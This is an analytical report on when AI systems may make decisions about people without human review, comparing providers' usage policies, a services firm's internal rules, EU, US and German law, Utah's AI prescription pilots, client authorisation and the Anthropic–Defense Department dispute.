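In high-risk domains, Google bars customers from automating decisions "without human supervision" if the decisions have a "material detrimental impact" on people's rights. Supervision is weaker than review, so it may be enough for a human to monitor the system without reviewing each decision. Google's rule is also more permissive than Anthropic's towards favourable decisions, because the word "detrimental" excludes them in every domain. A lender could approve loans automatically, for example, as long as the approvals did the borrowers no material harm.

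Google adopted this wording in December 2024. Its announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, described the update as simpler language, with no new policies or changes in enforcement. The update did add exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. The policy also allows exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, and doesn't rule them out for automated decisions.

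Microsoft bases its rule on consequences rather than sectors. Customers may not let an application make decisions or take actions without "appropriate human oversight" if it may have a consequential impact on someone's legal or financial position, job or life opportunities, or human rights, or may cause physical or psychological harm. This covers uses that a list of sectors might miss, such as closing a trader's account on an online marketplace. But customers have to judge for themselves whether a consequence is serious enough and which oversight is appropriate.

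In April 2025 Microsoft added a section on systems that decide and act with little or no human intervention. Customers must give people adequate controls to monitor these systems, detect anomalies and intervene when appropriate, especially where an action is sensitive or irreversible and could cause harm. They must also document each system's capabilities and limits. Microsoft therefore accepts a human on the loop in at least some cases, but it doesn't specify whether one supervisor could adequately oversee seven claims a minute.

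Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, classes "automated determinations about individuals" in areas such as employment, healthcare and insurance as high-risk activities. *Cohere Usage Policy*, a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, treats this as an absolute prohibition. The definition doesn't mention human review, so its scope depends on whether a determination still counts as automated after a person has reviewed it.

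A customer can reasonably conclude that Cohere permits decisions that a person has approved, but only by reading documents other than its usage policy. Cohere's older *Usage Guidelines* ruled out feeding the model's output into larger decision-making systems "without a human in the loop". Its *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* lists "Human-outside-the-loop" among the uses that violate its guidelines.

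### Wipro's documented sign-off

Wipro requires documented sign-off from authorised personnel for these restricted uses: hiring; staff assessment, promotion and discipline; decisions on eligibility for credit, insurance or other financial products; legal advice to clients; medical decision support; and content moderation that affects someone's access to a service. None of the providers' lists includes this kind of content moderation, although Microsoft's test could cover it.

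It isn't entirely clear whether the authorised person signs off each decision or the system as a whole. Wipro requires the sign-off before anyone makes a decision or relies on an output, which suggests that each decision needs its own. But its AI governance team also takes part in the formal sign-off of high-risk deployments, and a project manager could easily mistake approval of a system for approval of everything it does.

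Wipro doesn't require the authorised person to be competent in the field or to have the power to change the output. A signed form also proves little more than that somebody signed it. A firm that borrowed Wipro's clause would benefit from adding Anthropic's definition of a qualified reviewer.

Wipro has some requirements that the providers don't. Any AI system that makes or influences decisions about people must undergo documented bias testing across relevant demographic groups before deployment. If the tests reveal material bias, developers must fix it before anyone deploys the system. Bias tests can find a pattern that a handler reviewing one claim at a time would miss, for example that the agent refuses claims from one district twice as often as from another. Developers must also audit systems before deployment and at regular intervals.

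### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from making automated decisions about people's creditworthiness, employment or housing. It required professional review only for legal, medical and financial advice to consumers. It did not mention claims handling by name.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, replaced the bans on automated credit, employment and housing decisions with a review requirement. In seven high-risk areas, including insurance claims processing, a qualified professional had to review advice and subjective decisions before they became final. Anthropic explained in *Updating our Usage Policy* that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. Lenders could now automate credit decisions, provided a professional reviewed them. The practical difference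 may have been small, because a decision that a loan officer had properly reviewed was arguably never automated.

The next revision, which Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced in August, limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. It took effect on 15 September 2025. According to the wording preserved in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, companies had to disclose the use of AI only if they presented the model's output directly to individuals or consumers. A services firm that sent fraud scores to an insurer could have argued that it was dealing with another business and so owed the claimant neither a reviewer nor a disclosure, even if the insurer refused every claim with a high score.

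Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's requirements have applied to anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation, regardless of who buys the service. The person the resulting decision is about must be told that AI was involved. The human reviewer no longer has to be a "qualified professional" but must have relevant training or experience, so a claims handler with ten years in the job and no formal credential qualifies.

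Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revision as clarification. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, likewise reports that by Anthropic's account the duties are the same and only their scope is more precise. That is fair for the basic duty, since a qualified human still has to review the output. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that automatically published media content had been dropped from the high-risk list. The revision also changes the requirements for the firm with the fraud scores and for an insurer that wants to pay claims without a reviewer.

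### Logs and kill switches don't replace the reviewer

For decisions about people, none of the six companies' policies allows an audit log or a kill switch to replace human review. Anthropic requires that someone be able to stop a system at any time, but only when Claude controls physical equipment that could injure people. Wipro's audits and bias tests supplement the human sign-off.

Microsoft's rule for autonomous systems comes closest to accepting a substitute for human review, because a customer could meet part of it with a monitoring screen and a stop button, though a person would still have to use them. A weekly look at the log would be hard to defend as "supervision" under Google's policy, since someone who first sees a refusal a week later has had no chance to supervise it.

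Anthropic's policy gives some support to the general rule's exception for legal mandates. Anthropic tells users to follow local law if it conflicts with the high-risk requirements, so a law that required a decision without a reviewer would take priority. Anthropic doesn't require a compensating control in such cases, so a company that wants to make its exceptions conditional on other safeguards will have to write that condition itself.

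### Enforcement

Providers enforce these policies mainly by monitoring how customers use their models and cutting off those who break the rules. Until 2022 OpenAI also checked applications in advance. According to its changelog, in October of that year it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI may now cut off customers who break its rules, but they can appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

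Rijo points out that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, and can now act if it suspects one. It can warn a customer or limit, suspend or end their access. Microsoft can withdraw a service at its sole discretion from customers it deems to have broken its code of conduct.

None of these documents describes a customer losing access for leaving out human review. Such violations must be hard to detect, because a provider can see that a model recommended refusing a claim but can't tell from the output whether a handler then read the file, glanced at it or never opened it. However, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the terms for using Claude through Amazon's cloud service require customers to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about their use. To answer such a request, the services firm would need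 records of who reviewed each refusal, when, and what they changed.

A person whose insurance claim an agent has refused has little part in enforcing these policies. OpenAI's appeals are for users who dispute its enforcement, and the claimant isn't necessarily a user. The client is more likely to apply pressure. Cornelißen observes that once a rule is explicit, a customer or a company's own lawyers can hold a product team to it. For instance, before signing a contract, an insurer could ask the services firm to show that it complies with Anthropic's policy.

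A provider can also change its policy at any time. Armilla AI's *Evolving Generative AI Usage Policies Create New Uncertainties for Insurers* warns that providers' rules can go further than the regulations where a customer operates. Armilla sells insurance for AI risks, so it has an interest in stressing the uncertainty, but Anthropic has rewritten its high-risk rules three times since 2023, which supports Armilla's point. Armilla also notes that a firm can avoid providers' use restrictions by moving its agent to a model with an open-source licence such as Apache 2.0. After that, only the law, the firm's contracts and its own policy can require it to employ a reviewer.

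## When the law requires, permits or forbids decisions without a human

A law can require a decision to be made without a human, permit this on conditions, leave the question open or forbid it. Only a law that requires it is a legal mandate, but people who want an exception to their company's policy may describe any favourable law as one.

| What the law does | Example | Effect on the general rule |
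|---|---|---|
| Requires automation | Emergency braking in new EU cars | The exception for legal mandates applies to that function |
| Permits it on conditions | Automated tax assessments in Germany, AI prescription renewals in Utah | No mandate, because the organisation can keep its reviewer |
| Doesn't address it | Home insurance claims under the EU's AI Act | No mandate, and other laws may still apply |
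| Forbids it | AI refusals of medically necessary care in California | No exception is available, even if the client agrees |

### Emergency braking

The clearest mandates for automated decisions come from vehicle safety law. An automatic emergency braking system applies a car's brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Since July 2024, the EU's General Safety Regulation (2019/2144) has required all new cars and vans to have a system that responds to vehicles and obstacles. Since July 2026, the system has also had to respond to pedestrians and cyclists.

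A human would be too slow to approve a car's automatic braking. A car at 62 mph covers about 28 metres a second, so if a driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice a stopped lorry and react, the car travels about 42 metres before it begins to slow. An insurer, by contrast, can usually hold a claim for an hour with little harm.

Even so, the regulation requires that drivers be able to override the automatic braking system. They can also switch it off through a deliberate sequence of actions, but it comes back on when they next start the car. Drivers rarely have time to override it in an emergency, so the decision to brake is usually still fully autonomous. A company that the law actually requires to automate a decision could likewise keep whatever human control the law and the available time allow.

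The United States has a similar rule, but carmakers don't have to comply yet. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that new cars and light trucks will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They will also have to brake automatically at up to 90 mph when they are about to hit a vehicle, and at up to 45 mph when they are about to hit a pedestrian. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Carmakers have challenged the rule in court, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

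Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate. The agency has proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The title of its 24 November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, wrongly implies that the extension is final. NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

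Nearly all new American cars have automatic braking anyway. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers voluntarily pledged to fit it and have now done so for the heaviest vehicles the pledge covered. The US legal mandate is still about three years away, so a carmaker can't yet cite it as the reason for its braking system.

### Permission in European data protection law

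Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR permits, but does not require, a solely automated decision if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person. An organisation can usually comply with such a law and still have someone review the decision. The GDPR itself guarantees the person a right to human intervention under the exceptions for contracts and consent, but under this exception the authorising law sets the safeguards, so their strength varies.

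Under section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A tax that depends only on a car's engine size and emissions could qualify, but a decision on whether someone has been careless could not. Under section 24, the authority must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic process would miss.

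The German tax code lets tax offices assess people automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing an explanation in the return's free-text field. People can therefore get a human review before the decision, without officials having to review every return.

In Germany, section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act also lets private insurers decide a claim automatically if they grant what the person asked for. The section permits other automated decisions only under binding fee rules for medical treatment, and if the insurer doesn't fully grant a patient's request, the patient can ask for a human to intervene. This resembles Anthropic's distinction between paying a claim in full and refusing one. A German insurer could rely on the section to let the claims agent pay for a burnt kitchen, but would need another legal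 basis to let it refuse.

The UK has relaxed its rules more broadly. Before February 2026, an organisation needed one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision by solely automated means. The Data (Use and Access) Act now generally allows such decisions if the organisation informs the person and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The claims agent could refuse a kitchen claim under the general rule. If the claimant also sought compensation for burns and the agent read their medical records, the stricter limits would apply.

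### A diagnostic test without a doctor

Regulators can also permit a single product based on evidence about it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the images.

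*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of each person's eyes, which specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The researchers decided in advance that the system had to detect more than 85% of people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others.

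Complete results were available for 819 people. The system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (89.5%), meeting both targets. It referred 65 people unnecessarily and wrongly cleared 25, about 4% of the 581 it cleared. A specialist can correct an unnecessary referral at the next appointment, but someone wrongly cleared may wait a year for another test.

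Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, and the company funded the trial. But the targets were fixed beforehand and an outside reading centre supplied the correct answers, so the trial is much better evidence than a company's own review of its system's output. The trial didn't compare the system with the eye examinations these patients would otherwise have had, so we can't tell from it which would have missed fewer cases.

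The FDA limited its authorisation to adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The authorisation allows clinics to use the system without a doctor reading the images, but doesn't require them to.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created by a 2024 law, can temporarily waive some state rules to let a company test AI. Its director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that the office considers products without a "good regulatory pathway", either because the law is ambiguous or because it forbids them (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

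In October 2025 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. Doctronic could request one extension of up to another 12 months. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The approved list of 191 drugs includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may not write new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled substances (drugs under special legal restrictions, often because of the risk of addiction).

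Patients verify their identity, photograph their old prescription label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The AI must send complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can request one themselves. The agreement then reduces physician review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
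2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The first phase has a human in the loop. From the second phase on, no physician needs to see a routine renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. A pharmacist still sees it, knows that an AI issued it and can refer it to a physician before the patient gets the drug. But a pharmacist who can't see the patient's answers to the AI lacks the information to review the renewal meaningfully.

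The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against the company for these renewals. Patients keep their right to sue if the AI harms them, and privacy law and federal law still apply. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene. This permission is weaker than IDx-DR's authorisation, because the FDA could decide to intervene without any change in the law.

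The pilot was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. Fierce Healthcare reports the results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. One or the other found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious.

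The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but not lower it. The physicians also worked with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck from the State of Utah for its medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is encouraging if the evaluation confirms it.

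If these rates hold, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 patients who request it, and in about 22 of those cases neither physician would find the renewal appropriate. In the third phase, a random check of 5–10% of renewals would catch only one or two of these. The check could show that the error rate had risen, but it would miss most individual errors. Doctronic has said it can tune the system to approve more cases. If it does, the agreement rates from the first phase may no longer apply.

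About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, which it planned to measure in later phases.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in April and complained that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason answers the objection only for the pilot's first phase.

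The conditions for moving to those later phases are vague. The Doctronic agreement lists measures such as how often the system agrees with physicians, but sets no minimum. The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter terms for the state's second pilot, with a company called Legion that renews psychiatric medication. It requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may measure agreement differently.

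Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

Utah has since expanded the programme. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). That month it also allowed an AI system to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

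### When the law is silent

Legislators wrote many laws without considering whether a machine might make the decision. Other laws cover some automated decisions but leave out similar ones. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but its list doesn't include handling home insurance claims. A company's policy can therefore class an AI agent that handles these claims as high-risk even though the Act doesn't.

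When one law has a gap, others may still apply. The GDPR covers the agent's decisions about people in the EU, and insurance and discrimination law apply whether a person or a machine refuses the claim. Even if no law mentions automation, the insurer can still use a human reviewer, so the general rule requires one unless the client has authorised the agent to decide alone.

### When the law requires a human

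California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the relevant clinical issues must make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. The law doesn't set a minimum time for this review.

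The ban still allows an insurer to use AI to sort requests or summarise medical records. But the insurer can't waive the ban by authorising a supplier's system to refuse care. A company policy that allows exceptions when a client authorises them should therefore state that these exceptions never override a legal prohibition.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a camera feed against a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If a shop's system identified a customer as a known thief, a guard couldn't throw them out based on the match alone.

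Two reviewers should catch more errors than one, as long as they don't make the same ones. If each would independently accept one false match in ten, both would accept only one in a hundred. But if both look at the same blurred photograph, they may well make the same mistake, and the second check adds much less. The Act also lets EU or national law remove the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great damage, if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

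### What Article 14 requires of other systems

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Providers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The oversight needed depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context.

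Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to suitably qualified people and support them. A bank might comply by having trained staff monitor its credit-scoring system and intervene in doubtful cases. Decisions they neither examined nor had time to override would still be fully autonomous. A regulator might decide that such oversight wasn't effective, but the Act doesn't say what share of decisions people must examine. A company that complies with Article 14 may therefore still breach a policy requiring human review of every decision.

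These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, and both normally fall under the earlier date.

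Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has mainly given itself more time and left the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems largely unchanged. The delay does not permit companies to remove human reviewers, because Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts solely automated decisions, and a company that has copied Article 14 of the AI Act into its own policy still has to follow that policy.

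### Waivers in the US government

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must, among other things, test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, train the people who operate them and ensure suitable human oversight. They had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact systems that don't meet the requirements, although they can waive some of these safeguards.

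An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB and reassess it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

The first ground fits cases like emergency braking, where waiting for a human would make people less safe. The second is easier to abuse, since an agency with a large backlog of benefit applications could argue that human review gets in the way of its work. The memorandum is also weaker than the general rule in that it doesn't make a waiver conditional on a compensating control.

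M-25-21 binds agencies rather than private companies, though an agency can pass the memo's requirements on through contracts. If an agency waives human oversight for a system that a contractor runs, the contractor may have the agency's permission to proceed without a reviewer, but it isn't legally required to do so.

### Testing a claimed mandate

Anyone who asks for the legal-mandate exception should be able to name the provision they rely on. The company's lawyers can then check four things:

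1. The provision binds this company now. The US braking rule fails this test until its compliance date arrives.
2. It covers this particular decision. A duty to brake automatically doesn't extend to a carmaker that wants to report bad drivers to their insurers.
3. It imposes an obligation. Words such as "may" or "authorised" usually indicate permission, as in section 35a of the German act.
4. The company would break the law if a person had to approve each decision first.

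A law can meet the last two conditions without mentioning automation. Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the eurozone to offer euro transfers that arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. No bank could have a clerk approve each transfer in that time. A law that gave an insurer 30 days to answer a claim would not require automation, because the services firm could hire enough reviewers, perhaps about 104, to check all the claims agent's decisions by the deadline. The cost of hiring them may still be a reason to ask the client for authorisation.

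Even a real mandate covers only the step that the law requires. A bank that must send a payment within ten seconds can still have a person decide afterwards whether to close the customer's account.

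## What a client can authorise

Even when no law requires an AI system to decide alone, a company can ask its client for permission to let it do so. The services firm in the example could employ about 104 reviewers, but it might prefer to ask the insurer to let the claims agent work without them. The insurer can agree only on its own behalf, so it can't waive the claimant's rights, legal requirements or the terms of the company whose model the agent runs on.

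### Whose permission counts

In the example, 250 of the agent's 400 daily errors are payments it shouldn't have made, which cost the insurer £200,000 a day. The insurer may accept that loss rather than pay for reviewers, even if that is a poor bargain, because the money is its own.

Suppose the other 150 errors are wrong refusals and reductions. At £800 each, they cost claimants £120,000 a day, and the insurer can't accept that loss on their behalf. If an insurance policy covers a burnt kitchen, the claimant has a right to the money whatever the insurer has agreed with its supplier.

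The insurer can't sign away its legal duties either. Under the EU's Solvency II Directive, it remains fully responsible for its obligations when it outsources a function. If the services firm processes personal data on the insurer's behalf, as Innowise does for its clients, the GDPR also requires the firm to warn the insurer when it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. An authorisation to refuse claims without review is such an instruction unless an exception in Article 22 applies.

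The model provider's terms also limit what a client can authorise. If the agent runs on Claude, a qualified person has to review every refusal, and the insurer can't waive that requirement. Anthropic's usage policy applies to the end users of products built on Claude as well as to the companies that build them, so the insurer may be bound by it too. Innowise checks each AI vendor's terms on permitted use and records any restrictions before it approves a tool for a client's project. The services firm should do the same before it asks the insurer for an authorisation that the provider's terms may not let it use.

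If the system runs on Claude, the insurer can authorise it to act without a reviewer only when it pays in full. The services firm may still refuse, because the exception in its policy allows it to drop the reviewer but doesn't require it to.

### The claimant's contract and consent

Two of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR depend on the affected person. Article 22(2)(a) allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between that person and the organisation responsible for the data. Article 22(2)(c) allows one if the person has explicitly consented. The contract between the insurer and the services firm meets neither condition, because the claimant isn't a party to it.

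The claimant's own insurance policy might meet the first condition. Deciding a claim is clearly part of performing that contract, but it is less clear that a machine has to decide it alone. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, automation isn't "necessary" if a less intrusive method would also be effective. According to the same guidelines, volume can make routine human involvement impractical, as for an employer with tens of thousands of job applications. An insurer with 10,000 claims a day could cite that passage, but it would have to explain why it can't afford £25,000 a day for reviewers when the agent's errors cost £320,000.

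Some claimants have no contract with the insurer. If the kitchen fire also damaged a neighbour's wall, the neighbour may claim against the policyholder's insurance, but Article 22(2)(a) can't cover the decision on that claim.

The European Commission has proposed relaxing this condition. Its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 would let an organisation rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the decision. That would remove the main objection to the insurer's argument, because the availability of 104 reviewers would no longer matter. The decision would still have to be necessary for a contract with the affected person, so the neighbour's position wouldn't change. The proposal is in a different bill from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties, so the adoption of that bill in July 2026 didn't change Article 22. The existing wording applies until the European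 Parliament and the Council approve an amendment and it takes effect.

Asking for the person's consent seems the more respectful route, but under the GDPR that consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Under the regulation's preamble, consent is unlikely to be valid where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and it isn't free if refusing it brings a detriment. A claimant without a working kitchen is in a weak position. If the insurer offers an automated answer today or a human one in eight weeks, nearly everyone in that position will consent to the automated one, and their consent will show very little about what they think of automated decisions. A job applicant who fears that refusing will count against them is similarly placed.

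Consent means more when the alternative is nearly as good. Some people with a small, simple claim would sensibly choose a quick automated answer, and it would be patronising to forbid it. But they only have a real choice if the insurer employs enough handlers for those who decline. If one claimant in ten declined, the handlers would have 1,000 claims a day. At five minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work, or ten handlers.

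Under either ground, the person keeps the right to ask for human intervention and contest the decision. If the claimant burnt their hands in the fire and the agent also reads their medical records, the contract ground isn't enough under Article 22(4). The insurer would need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### Approval in practice

Many contracts don't mention AI, often because the parties signed them before anyone expected to use it. Wipro treats this silence as a refusal. Its staff must not use AI on a client's work without explicit approval, and the account lead must discuss it with the client before anyone deploys a tool. This default can delay harmless uses, such as drafting minutes, but it is right for decisions about people, because a client that hired a firm with experienced claims handlers may reasonably assume that they handle the claims.

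At Wipro, every AI use for a client needs a risk assessment as well as the client's approval, and the policy doesn't let a client waive Wipro's own sign-off on credit and insurance decisions. A services firm with a similar policy would therefore have to add an exception to it to allow fully autonomous decisions, even with the client's approval.

Model providers grant exceptions too. OpenAI may exempt partners from some restrictions in its usage policies, case by case, for uses it considers beneficial to society. It looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It may require written terms, and the exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. If OpenAI exempted the services firm's agent for one insurer's home claims, the firm couldn't assume the exemption also covered motor claims. The only example OpenAI gives of such a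 use is national security and law enforcement, so it is hard to predict whether OpenAI would exempt an insurer that wanted to save money on handlers.

Anthropic's route is narrower. It may agree to different use restrictions with "certain governmental customers", tailored to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges that the contract and safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. Its policy gives private companies no equivalent way to change the human review requirement. A benefits agency could ask for such an agreement, but the insurer would have to hire reviewers or use another model.

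### What investment mandates can teach

Investors delegated decisions in writing long before anyone used AI agents. Under a discretionary mandate, a client lets an investment manager buy and sell without asking before each trade. The mandate sets limits, which might include capping any one company at 5% of the portfolio and ruling out borrowing. EU rules require the manager to check that the service suits the client and to report regularly. If the portfolio falls 10% from its value at the start of the reporting period, the manager has to tell the client by the end of the business day on which that happens.

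An authorisation for an AI agent can include the same written limits, regular reports and alarm at a fixed level of loss. But the client who signs it may not bear the loss. An investor who signs a careless mandate loses their own savings, whereas an insurer may lose nothing when an agent it carelessly authorised wrongly refuses a claim.

Pension trustees are a closer parallel, because they delegate decisions about other people's money. Under the UK's Pensions Act 1995, trustees can leave investment choices to a fund manager. They avoid responsibility for the manager's mistakes only if they have taken reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the manager has suitable knowledge and experience and is doing the work competently. An insurer that authorises a claims agent should have to show at least as much, and arguably more, since trustees must act in the members' interests, whereas an insurer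 saves money each time a valid claim fails.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The best-known dispute over what a client can authorise AI to do concerns weapons and surveillance. The client, the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses.

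The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

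In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objected to fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance for different reasons. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's models were too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted. His objection to domestic surveillance concerned gaps in the law. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If the law doesn't yet restrict this, a promise to use a model lawfully offers little protection.

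The department held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised the practical concern that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael later said that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for exceptions to its two restrictions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

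That worry is reasonable in principle, because an insurer wouldn't want a supplier that might stop settling claims during a flood, but there was little evidence for it in this case. No one disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, or see the department's prompts. Its two restrictions existed only in the contract, so the department knew about them in advance and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. This also weakens Anthropic's safeguards, because a provider that can't see how a client uses its model has to trust the client to follow the contract.

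Anthropic did not give way by the 27 February deadline. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on national security systems.

### OpenAI's different terms

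OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the same time. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three things OpenAI's technology may not be used for: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The published contract is looser. It permits all lawful purposes and prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also prohibits the system from making other high-stakes decisions only where they already require a human's approval.

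Under that wording, the client's own policy determines part of what the client may do. If the department dropped a requirement for human control, the clause might no longer prohibit anything. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes don't loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published language and Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The quoted text cites one directive by date, but the clause on human control has no date, which favours their reading.

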